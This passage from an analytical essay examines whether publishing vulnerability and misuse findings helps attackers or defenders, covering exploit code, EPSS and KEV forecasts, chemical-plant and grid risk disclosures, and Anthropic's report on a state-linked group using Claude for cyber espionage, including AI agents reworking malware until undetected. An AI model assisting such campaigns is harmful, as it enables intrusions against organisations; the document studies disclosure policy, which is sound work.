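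Cyentia's data contain evidence on both sides. Volume 6 found only a very weak link between how widely organisations use a product and how often attackers target it, so the software's popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Volume 7 repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a victim's machine remotely, and the difference grew to nearly 30-fold. But 21% of first attacks in Volume 6 came before the exploit code was public, so the code can't have prompted them and may have been written in response.

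An earlier report in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that detected attacks rose five-fold when exploit code came out. This is more persuasive evidence of an effect, because a flaw doesn't become easier to exploit or more valuable on the day someone publishes code for it. However, news coverage that day may also draw attackers' attention, and security companies may use the code to update their sensors to recognise the attack. Volume 7 found little evidence that better detection explains the earlier attacks, since fewer than 0.2% of detections came on the first day that sensors could recognise them.

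The studies make it likely that publishing exploit code leads to earlier and more widespread attacks. They are much weaker evidence that publishing a ranking or a summary does the same, because neither gives an attacker a working tool.

### Public forecasts of which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the closest thing in software security to a public misuse forecast. It gives each publicly listed flaw a daily score estimating the chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. More than 170 experts develop EPSS through FIRST, an international association of security teams, and anyone can see the scores.

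*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described the first version of the system, which estimated the probability that attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months. The paper examined 25,159 flaws, 3.7% of which attackers had exploited, to find which of 16 features were associated with exploitation. Each feature adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula converts into a probability. The paper illustrates this with BlueKeep, a serious flaw in Microsoft's remote desktop software.

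| Feature of BlueKeep | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every flaw | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Ten references in the public record | +2.42 |
| Code built into an attack toolkit | +2.00 |
| Exploit code published | +1.50 |
| Lets an attacker run programs | +0.57 |
| Works remotely | +0.23 |
| Total | 2.98 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−total), which comes to 95%. Without the two entries for exploit code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. The points reflect how often code and attacks occur together, so they have the same weakness as the 15-fold comparison and don't show that publishing the code raised the probability from 37% to 95%.

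The second version of EPSS shortened the forecast to 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) described the third version, which kept that period and used 1,477 features. It combines many decision trees, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones. One feature records whether a flaw appears in the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. The list is kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

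The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog began in November 2021, and US federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws on it by set dates, as *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) explains. After four and a half years it contained 1,612 flaws, according to Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*. It records past attacks, but defenders use it to decide what to fix next, and attackers could read it as a list of methods that work. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* reported that the catalog was missing about 94% of flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation.

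### Why accurate forecasts can't show whether attackers use them

The third version of EPSS did well in its main test. Jacobs and colleagues made forecasts for December 2022 and flagged the flaws with scores of at least 36%. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of the flagged flaws that month, and those flaws made up 67.8% of all the flaws they tried to exploit.

This success comes partly from predicting that old attacks will continue. Sensors had recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws over six and a half years, and nearly 8,000 flaws were attacked in that single month. Spotting a flaw before its first known use is harder. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of flaws on KEV had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

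Neither result shows whether attackers consult the scores. Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 50%. If nobody reads the scores and the forecast is right, attackers use 50 of the flaws. If attackers do read them, they might pick 20 flaws they would otherwise have ignored, while defenders patch so quickly that attackers give up on 20 others. The total would still be 50, and the forecast would look just as accurate even though it had changed what both sides did.

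Even a one-sided response would be hard to see. If attackers favoured high-scoring flaws, their attacks would make the forecast more accurate. The developers would then train the next version on those attacks, and the attackers' response would become part of the normal pattern the model learns. A KEV listing might likewise predict further attacks because attackers read the list, or because they were already using the flaw, and the model would give the listing the same weight either way.

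In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, thought hackers might choose flaws that defenders were less likely to notice. In 2023 they suggested that attackers might move to low-scoring flaws if defenders neglected them, but said they knew of no evidence that this had happened. Both concerns are about attackers avoiding high-scoring flaws. The EPSS papers don't examine whether attackers start with those flaws, which is the usual worry about misuse forecasts.

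Press coverage has claimed more than the evidence shows about whether attackers monitor CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. The Register's *Ransomware criminals love CISA's KEV list* (2025) reported research suggesting that attackers actively monitor such databases, and a finding that criminals had used about one in three KEV entries for extortion. Attackers may well monitor the list, but the overlap doesn't prove it, because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Ransomware gangs would therefore have exploited some listed flaws even if none of them had ever seen the list.

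Severity scores, which rate how much damage a flaw could do and are public for most flaws, provide another hint, though a weak one. Cyentia found in Volume 7 that attacks built up at about the same pace whatever the score, and concluded that attackers pay little attention to it. But its charts show only how quickly attacks reached their eventual total, so the curves could look similar even if attackers used severe flaws far more often.

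There appears to be no causal study of how attackers respond to EPSS or KEV. A change of EPSS version would be a good opportunity for one. When the third version replaced the second, some scores would have jumped although nothing about the flaws had changed. A researcher could check whether attacks then rose more on those flaws than on similar flaws whose scores stayed the same. FIRST keeps a public archive of daily scores and records of model versions, which *Ties at the Top* (2026) cites. The researcher would also need daily counts of attacks on each flaw, but security companies keep most of those private.

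## How governments have handled published terrorism risk assessments

Terrorists attack chemical plants and power grids too rarely for researchers to learn much from counting the attacks, so officials deciding what to publish about these targets have had to rely almost entirely on argument. Researchers can count attacks on software because attackers try thousands of flaws every month. Physical targets also take longer to fix. A refinery may need years to replace a dangerous chemical, while a software vendor can often patch a program within weeks.

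### Worst-case accidents at American chemical plants

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress later required American plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules require each plant to estimate how far a toxic cloud, fire or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. Plants must usually do the same for a more likely accident. About 15,000 plants had filed plans by 2000.

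Congress wanted the public to see the plans, and the EPA considered putting them online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search them anonymously for a plant to attack, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a rule the EPA and Department of Justice proposed in response to the dispute. The EPA agreed to keep the accident scenarios off the internet, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release the whole database on request.

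The US Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* in 1999. The Act exempted chemical facilities' worst-case accident scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. It also ordered the government to assess the danger of posting the scenarios online and the safety benefits of disclosing them, and then to write permanent rules.

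The Act made it a crime for officials to release a statewide or national ranking of named plants based on the scenarios, with fines of up to $1 million for a year's violations. Officials could still tell the public the facts about any plant, as long as they didn't reproduce the restricted pages or the database. Congress treated the ranking as an attention hazard, more dangerous than the separate facts behind it.

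The Justice Department reached a similar view in its assessment. It sorted the scenario data into three groups by how useful they would be to an attacker, and the final rule of August 2000 largely followed that ranking.

| Data | Danger if posted online | Where the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the release would travel, people and schools within reach, maps | Greatest, because an attacker could compare plants | On paper, mainly in reading rooms |
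| Chemical, quantity, rate and cause of the release | Appreciable | Mostly on paper, with a few technical values online |
| Safety systems, such as dikes | Least, or already easy to find | Online |

The department put comparison first, ahead of the second group, which is the closest to instructions, and the third, which describes defences. It reasoned that comparison would let an attacker pick the most damaging of 15,000 targets. It acknowledged that a skilled person could work out much of this from public sources, but thought a ready-made database would make it available to people without that skill.

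There was little evidence that attackers would use the database. Nobody had yet deliberately caused a chemical release from an American plant, although police had stopped two plots in the previous two years. Critics noted that the criminals in the American cases already knew the plants they had targeted. The final rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), answered that the cases proved criminals had considered such attacks. This is a fair point about motive, but criminals who already knew their targets did not need a national database.

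The EPA had firmer figures for accidents. From mid-1994 to mid-1999, plants reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter. The agency argued that publicity would push companies to prevent some accidents. Its main evidence was the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of industrial pollution. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988, while industrial production had risen 28%.

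Critics pointed out, and the EPA accepted, that companies had other reasons to cut emissions. The EPA's better evidence was that plants the press had labelled the worst polluters cut their emissions faster than others. Plants with unusually high figures tend to improve anyway, but the EPA reported that even among low-emission plants, those that had received bad press cut more.

The EPA also found that people used information far more when someone had already compared and explained it. The roughly 3,200 local emergency committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for data on hazardous chemicals, while Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters, drew more than half a million page views a month. The public was therefore most likely to use rankings, but these made the comparisons that the Justice Department most wanted to keep from attackers, and the two agencies could not give them to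 residents without giving them to everyone else.

### The reading-room compromise

The final rule created at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), anyone who shows photo identification and signs in can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, wherever the plants are in the country. People can also read the scenarios for plants that are in their own emergency-planning district or threaten it. They can take notes but not copies. A separate online service shows whether an accident at one or more plants might reach a given address.

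At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 plans. A hundred people could finish in 15 months, though they would have to show identification and copy everything out by hand. The limit makes it hard to rebuild the database, but it barely slows someone who has already picked out a few plants.

Restricting access to the scenarios also discouraged people who were allowed to see them. The EPA reported in 2000 that many local officials would not obtain the information, or discuss it with residents, for fear of breaking the law by accident, even though the Act punished only wilful disclosure.

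The Department of Justice and EPA admitted that they could not estimate how many deaths publication or restriction would prevent or cause. They favored caution because a deliberate release would probably do more harm than an accident, and because publication would help attackers immediately while safety improvements would take time. The restriction has now lasted 26 years, but the second reason supports a delay better than a permanent restriction, because the safety improvements would eventually arrive and then continue every year.

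### The chemical plant rules in 2025 and 2026

The reading-room rules were still in force in August 2026. The EPA (2026) describes the limit as ten plants a year, but the regulation allows ten a month. The agency also acknowledges that there are few reading rooms and that they are generally far from the communities at risk. Residents can ask their local emergency committee instead, but a 2023 survey listed 1,236 committees as inactive or of unknown status and 2,554 as active.

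The recent dispute concerns the rest of each plan, such as chemical names and accident records, which the 1999 Act doesn't restrict. In 2017 the EPA required plants to give specified information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's view that collecting public facts in one place helps criminals choose a target. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It also opened a searchable website, the Public Data Tool. Coming Clean (2025), an environmental health coalition, pointed out that the website never included the worst-case scenarios.

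In March 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, partly for national security reasons. The website went offline the next month. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported that chemical industry lobbyists had asked for its removal.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed writing the website into its regulations, but without the map and with searches only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer requests, a duty the agency had estimated would cost them $12.8 million a year. On 12 November, The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

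The EPA says it knows of no new data linking the publication of such information to more crime or deliberate releases. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objected that the agency had not substantiated its security argument. Removing the map seems to offer little protection, since anyone who knows a plant's name can usually find it on an ordinary map. The removal would inconvenience a resident near a county line more than an attacker, because the resident might not think to search the next county.

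In 2024 the agency relied on research that recorded 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries and found no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This suggests such attacks are rare, but it can't show that publishing the worst-case scenarios online would be safe, because the government has never done so.

### The botulinum toxin paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper that estimated how many people could die if terrorists put botulinum toxin in the US milk supply, and assessed which precautions would prevent it. The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it on 25 May, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to hold it back.

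Stewart Simonson, a senior official at the department, objected that the paper detailed weak points in the supply chain and the dose an attacker would need. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes his warning of "very serious public health and national security consequences". The dairy industry also opposed disclosure. The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all* reported that the journal waited about four weeks and published the paper on 28 June. The journal made no substantive changes.

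Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained the decision in an editorial. He wrote that the paper's figures on the minimum dose would not help a terrorist, and that any other information important to a terrorist was already available on the web, according to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*. He also expected publication to help defenders. The federal government was trying to get every milk processor to adopt safer pasteurisation, which was voluntary, and Alberts thought informed citizens and state governments could help it succeed.

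His first argument, about whether the paper contained new facts, doesn't fully answer Simonson's complaint about weak points, because a paper with no new facts can still draw attackers' attention to a weak point. The Justice Department had rejected much the same argument about chemical plants five years earlier.

By the time the journal made its decision, holding the paper back could have kept only the detailed analysis secret. Wein had already described the general scenario in a *New York Times* article in May, which started a public argument, according to the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*.

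Processors had already begun to fix the problem, which helped the case for publishing. Wein acknowledged that changes to pasteurisation since 2001 might have made his estimate of the toll too high (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He estimated that eliminating the threat would cost one cent per half-gallon of milk. Alberts agreed that the toll estimate might be too high but thought the warning was still useful.

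After publication, a department spokesman said that Simonson still disagreed and that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any consequences. The department and the Academy did have different incentives. Officials would take much of the blame for an attack, and few people would notice if secrecy slowed the repairs. The journal had reason to favor publication, since scientists expect to publish their work.

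No attack of this kind is publicly known to have followed. This is only weak evidence that the decision was right, since such an attack was unlikely either way.

### The study of nine critical substations

The grid study became public through a leak. In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told his staff to identify the most important electrical substations and simulate their loss. He later said he wanted to check two reports, from 1981 and 2012, that had found the government unprepared for attacks on the grid.

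Staff who worked on the study worried about sharing it. One senior official wrote that it would be "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks", according to the Department of Energy inspector general's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). Wellinghoff rejected a suggestion to show outsiders a generic simulation instead. He wanted the companies that owned the substations to protect them, which they could hardly do without knowing which ones they were.

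Between June and October 2013, Wellinghoff and his staff briefed industry, federal officials and congressional staff. Investigators found 103 confidentiality agreements signed by people in industry, but not all the federal and congressional recipients had signed one. Some Energy Department officials said they had received copies of the presentation, but Wellinghoff said outsiders had only viewed it.

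In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the study's most alarming result. The Associated Press' *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled* (2014) summarised it as a finding that losing nine substations could cause cascading failures in all three of the country's power networks. The country had about 45,000 transmission substations, according to Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014). The *Journal* did not print the list. Wellinghoff admitted discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist but denied giving specific information.

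In April the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014) reported that the department's experts believed at least one presentation should have been classified from the start. In August the department's classification officials reversed this and ruled that the study was unclassified, largely because its worst outcome was so unlikely.

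They noted that the study assumed peak output at all the targeted generating stations, the failure of every safety system and no ability to restore the lost substations. They concluded that even then the result would be separate "islands of power" for an unspecified time, not a total loss of electricity. The newspaper's readers, including any potential attackers, had read a much more frightening version.

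The commission's account had also changed. Staff described potentially devastating effects when briefing people about the need for protection, but when they asked for a ruling on secrecy, they described the scenarios as hypothetical and drawn from public documents. The inspector general observed that this had "discredited" the analysis. Both descriptions may have been honest, but each suited its purpose. Anyone who wants to both secure funding to address a threat and publish an analysis of it faces a similar temptation to adjust how dangerous the threat sounds.

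Officials said they left the study unclassified so that they could share it with power companies, many of whose staff had no security clearance. The inspector general replied that the government already had a programme for giving clearances to people in industry. Because the study was unclassified, the commission had no apparent way to punish a former official who disclosed it.

On 7 March, regulators ordered grid operators to draft physical security standards. The article about the nine substations appeared several days later, so it cannot have prompted the order. A more likely cause is the gun attack on the Metcalf substation in California in April 2013 and the press coverage it received in February 2014.

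### The Baltimore substation plot

In February 2023 federal prosecutors charged Brandon Russell and Sarah Clendaniel with conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore. According to the charging papers, Russell shared links to public infrastructure maps that showed where substations were. Clendaniel named five she planned to attack and said that hitting several on the same day would "completely destroy this whole city". She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 18 years in prison in 2024. A jury convicted Russell in 2025, and he was sentenced to 20 years.

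In its summary of the charges, the Justice Department mentions the maps but no published study of the grid. It does say that Russell described how a few attacks could cause a "cascading failure", which was also the central claim in coverage of the nine substations. He might have picked up the idea from that coverage, but engineers have used the phrase for decades and extremists were circulating their own material about attacking the grid, so he could also have found it elsewhere.

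A map shows where substations are, while a grid study can show which ones matter most. Clendaniel lived near Baltimore and chose targets around that city, which suggests that she picked from the substations nearby. The plot is good evidence that attackers use ordinary maps, but weak evidence that they use published analysis.

### The UK National Risk Register

The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified assessment, now called the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2023 edition covers 89 risks, including terrorism, floods and pandemics. The government wrote it partly for businesses and local emergency planners, most of whom cannot see the classified version.

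The register merges many attacks into broad entries. One entry covers conventional attacks on infrastructure but doesn't list the most vulnerable sites. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are grouped together in three entries, for smaller, medium and larger attacks, so a reader can't tell which type of weapon the government fears most. The government also leaves out some sensitive information.

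The register places each risk in one of five bands for likelihood, such as 1% to 5%, and one of five for impact. For deliberate attacks, the likelihood covers two years and combines attackers' intentions and abilities with the weakness of the target. The combined figure hides how weak the target is, which is what an attacker would most like to know.

Suppose terrorists have a 20% chance of attempting one kind of attack within two years and a 10% chance of succeeding if they try. The overall likelihood is 2%. Another kind has a 2.5% chance of being attempted and an 80% chance of success, which also comes to 2%. The register puts both in the same band, so neither an attacker nor the person protecting the second target can tell from the band that it is far easier to attack. This makes the register less useful for protecting that target. An attacker can still see which broad kinds of attack the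 government expects to do most damage.

### Comparing the four decisions

| Case | How specific the public version was | How quickly defenders could make repairs | What the public could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Named plants, but the most sensitive data only on paper | Often slowly | Press a local plant to change, prepare to evacuate |
| Milk | A whole industry, with details of its weak points | Fairly quickly, and work had begun | Press processors and state governments |
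| Grid | The number of critical substations, without their names | Slowly | Press regulators, prepare for blackouts |
| UK register | Broad kinds of attack | Depends on the risk | Plan for emergencies |

Specific information about a target is most dangerous when the target can't be repaired soon, which makes the chemical plants the hardest case. The EPA has found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a single refinery unit that uses hydrofluoric acid, so an attacker could use a ranking of plants for years before the owners finished changing them. The milk paper was easier to defend because a cheap repair was already under way.

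Residents near a chemical plant also have the strongest claim to be told about the risk, because they bear it whether it comes from an accident or an attack. A vague public report would leave them unable to tell whether they lived near a dangerous plant. Households can prepare for a blackout without knowing which nine substations matter, so the public version of the grid assessment could be vague without losing much, while the owners received the names.

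None of the four cases provides a usable count of attacks caused or prevented. Suppose terrorists would cause a serious release at a chemical plant once every 25 years on average if the scenarios stayed offline, and twice as often if they were posted. If attacks occur at random, the chance of going 20 years without a release would be 45% with the scenarios offline and 20% with them posted. So even if posting them doubled the risk, 20 years without a release would be only weak evidence about the effect of publication.

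The voice-cloning summary is closest to the milk case, because it names no banks and they could fix the weakness within weeks. A list of the banks that failed would be closer to a ranking of chemical plants, though banks could fix their weaknesses much faster. Customers would have a reasonable claim to see the list, since they could move their money, but fraudsters could use it to decide whom to call.

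## Checking whether defenders act on what is published

A public list of the banks that failed the voice test would protect people only if the banks changed their checks or customers moved their money. Similarly, if no defender acts on a misuse forecast, only attackers can gain from it.

Different kinds of defenders could act, and they need different things. Some need a *priority*, a reason to deal with this threat before others. Some already know what they want to do and need a *budget argument* to persuade whoever controls the money. Security teams often want *technical indicators*, which are traces of a particular attack that they can search for in their own records, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

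| Defender | What it could do about cloned voices | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Detect and ban users who clone voices for fraud | Indicators, such as the fraudsters' accounts or typical requests |
| Bank | Call customers back on a known number | A budget argument, such as the pass rate and likely losses |
| Police | Assign investigators to the gangs | A priority, and indicators such as phone numbers |
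| Legislators | Require banks to make a second check | A priority, with evidence that banks won't act unprompted |
| The public | Ask the bank to switch off voice checks | One clear instruction |

### Whether disclosure makes vendors write patches

Software vendors offer the best test of whether disclosure prompts action, because researchers can date both the disclosure and the patch. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Two of the team also worked on the honeypot study. A journal published a later version of the paper as *An Empirical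 Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

The 137% is the increase in the chance that a vendor releases a patch at any given moment, if it hasn't already. For example, if 10% of unpatched flaws would normally get a patch in a given week, disclosure would raise that to about 22%.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If researchers mainly publish flaws that vendors have ignored, it will understate how much disclosure speeds up patching. But a flaw may also leak when its patch is nearly ready, and disclosure would then seem to have caused a patch that was coming anyway.

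Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data that the team released. It found that publicly disclosed flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, and suggested that this was because people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first. In a model that allowed for severity, year and type of vendor, patches took 35% longer under private reporting.

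That conclusion appears to be backwards. The model estimates the chance of a patch at each moment, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficient for private reporting is positive on average. This reading fits Arora and colleagues' finding that severe flaws and open-source software got patches faster, since the coefficients for both are also positive. On this reading, the chance of a patch at any given moment was about 35% higher on average for privately reported flaws. The result varies by year, however. For a flaw of average severity, the chance was nearly three times as high under private reporting in 2001 but 29% lower in 2003. The blog called the model's fit very poor, and the result does not independently confirm the 29 days.

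Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggest that vendors may have communicated better with the centre or valued its analysis. If banks behave the same way, they might pay more attention to a warning from their regulator than to the same warning on a security firm's website.

A vendor has a clear duty to fix its own product, so it is easier to persuade to act than many of the defenders in the table. Responsibility for voice fraud, for example, is split among the company that made the cloning software, the phone network and the bank, and each can read the same warning and expect another to deal with it.

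### How quickly organisations fix flaws on the KEV list

The KEV list is closer to a forecast, because it is meant to guide which flaws organisations fix first. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. The scans covered more than a million organisations but could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws. Organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

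Severity explains part of the gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations tend to fix severe flaws first. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones with the same top rating, but fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed. This is discouraging because the list should help most with medium-severity flaws, which defenders might put off fixing if they didn't know attackers were using them.

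Flaws that ransomware gangs had used were fixed about 2.5 times as fast as other flaws on CISA's list. CISA only began labeling the flaws used by gangs in October 2023, so the label probably explains little of the difference. Defenders may have heard about the gangs from the news or their suppliers.

CISA's deadlines for fixing listed flaws allow a more useful comparison because they bind only federal agencies. Agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 54% on time and other organisations fixed 34%. Both groups could read the same list, so information alone can't explain the difference. The legal duty probably explains much of it, though agencies may also have had more help from CISA.

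Organisations met the deadline in only 40% of cases, and larger ones were faster. This suggests that the small banks in the voice-cloning example, which most need the warning, may be least able to act on it.

Recent figures suggest that many defenders lack time more than information. daily.dev's *Analysis of one billion CISA KEV remediation records exposes limits* summarises a study of repairs at 10,000 organisations over four years. Their teams closed 6.5 times as many repair requests, but the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%. According to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*, the study came from the security company Qualys and attributes the delays to reliance on manual repair. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual study of data breaches, also reports that the median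 time to patch rose from 32 days to 43.

When a team is already working at full capacity, a new warning mostly changes the order of its work. Suppose a team can make ten repairs a week and adds one to this week's list because of a forecast. Another repair then has to wait, so the forecast helps only if the new repair matters more than the delayed one.

### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

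Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The report sets out the stages of the attack and mentions kinds of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but it doesn't name specific tools or include technical indicators. In it, Anthropic advises security teams to experiment with AI for tasks such as threat detection and incident response.

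Many security specialists thought this was too little to act on. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He added that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist, writing as djnn, who argues that the main purpose of a threat report is to help other organisations find the same attack on their own networks. Such reports therefore usually list domain names, file fingerprints, phishing addresses and the attackers' tools. djnn also asked who was at risk and how a response team could recognise an AI agent on its network. The Stack pointed out that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had included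 such indicators in a report on another group believed to have links to China and to use AI.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic didn't want to give the indicators to the public.

Klein's reply answers the complaint only for organisations with such an agreement. The targets included chemical manufacturers, and a similar manufacturer without an agreement couldn't have searched its records for the same attackers. However, Anthropic had notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, so public indicators would mainly have helped victims it had missed and anyone the group attacked later. Beaumont's own point about existing detection also weakens the case for new indicators, at least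 for firms that have good detection tools and use them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had made things up and how often people had to step in. The answers would help a defender decide how urgently to prepare. She also mentioned prompts and code samples, which would be more useful to someone trying to copy the operation.

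A more favourable piece in SC Media called the technical details valuable for threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might proceed) and noted that outside verification takes time.

Anthropic itself took the clearest action. It banned the accounts, improved the software that detects hacking requests and began building systems to spot such attacks earlier. It could have done all of this without publishing anything, so none of it counts as a benefit of publication. The same is true of the changes it made to its detection after studying 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse. Only action by others, such as a rival developer looking for the same pattern among its own users, could count as a benefit. CyberScoop and The Stack name no organisation that changed its defences because of the November report.

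Anthropic partly answered the critics in its September 2026 report, which names malware and lists indicators such as attackers' internet addresses. But one of its cases suggests that some indicators will soon lose their value. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild any that was detected until it passed. A file fingerprint is unlikely to stop such a group's next intrusion, though it may help a victim discover an old one.

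### Warning fatigue and the publisher's own interest

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to warnings, which is known as warning fatigue. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reported that security alerts related to AI rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them, or about one in 17, were genuine risks. These alerts come automatically from a company's own systems, so they don't show how people respond to published reports, but the same staff often handle both.

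Long reports take up a lot of that limited attention. In *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, Schneier (2026) recommended another writer's summary of the September report, and the summary contained 117 findings. A security manager would still have to work out which of those required any change.

Publishers also have reasons to make their findings sound dramatic. The November report describes what Anthropic believed was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Klein gave CyberScoop a more modest description, in which people built the system that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's results before it moved to the next step. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The report mentions the human approvals and the fact that Claude sometimes invented results, but a hurried reader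 could easily conclude that such attacks need hardly any skill.

Some readers concluded that the report was mostly self-promotion. One security consultant described it as "90% Flex 10% Value". *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, agrees that such reports are marketing, because AI companies want customers to see that they detect and stop attacks. But it argues that security teams who dismiss the reports miss evidence that only those companies have and leave themselves unprepared.

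Forrester recommends using the reports to plan red-team tests and to persuade boards to increase budgets and protect jobs. It gives no example of a sceptical team that came to harm, and it sells advice to the kind of team whose budget would grow.

A report that persuades an organisation to spend more on security may still be a poor guide to how to spend the money. The Stack quotes Daniel Card, another security professional, who complained that most organisations can't get people to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about. A board alarmed by autonomous hackers might pay for a new AI product when fixing those problems would stop more attacks, including some of the AI-assisted ones.

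### When a private notice is enough

A private notice can achieve as much as publication when the publisher knows everyone who must act and they are willing and able to. A researcher who finds a way round one company's safeguards can tell that company. In the voice-cloning example, the firm can call the banks it tested. It can't easily reach every other bank with the same weakness, but a regulator or trade association probably could.

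Publicity is more useful when the firm that should act is reluctant to. The EPA's evidence on factory emissions suggests that bad press can get such firms to act. The threat of publicity may be enough. When Apple tightened its rules on apps that make fake nudes, it probably knew that investigators planned to publish. A vague public statement can also apply pressure, because a bank's customers can ask about its voice checks without knowing how to defeat them.

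Legislators usually need something public, because they have to justify a new law to colleagues and voters. The November report quickly drew the attention of Chris Murphy, a US senator. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already in the market. Meta had an interest too, because it released AI models for anyone to download and stood to lose from strict rules. Still, Anthropic's commercial interest gave opponents of regulation an easy answer to the report, which they might not have had if a university or government agency had made the same finding.

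Laws also take a long time. The European ban on AI nudifiers took effect more than seven years after the first coverage of DeepNude. A publisher who expects a legislature to close off a misuse route should assume that attackers can read the finding for years before that happens.

### A test of defender action

Before publishing a finding, the publisher should be able to write down four things:

1. **The reader.** Name a job and a kind of organisation, since "defenders" is too broad.
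2. **The action.** Choose something that this reader has the authority, money and staff to do.
3. **The date.** Estimate when the reader could finish, allowing for the work already waiting.
4. **The detail.** Include what the reader needs in order to act, and give a reason for anything more.

The sentence about small banks is for whoever runs telephone security at one. In response, the bank would call customers back on a known number, which it might manage within six weeks. The manager needs to know that a matching voice isn't enough to verify a caller, and may need the pass rate of 30 in 50 to get money for extra staff. The software, settings and script in the appendix wouldn't affect the decision.

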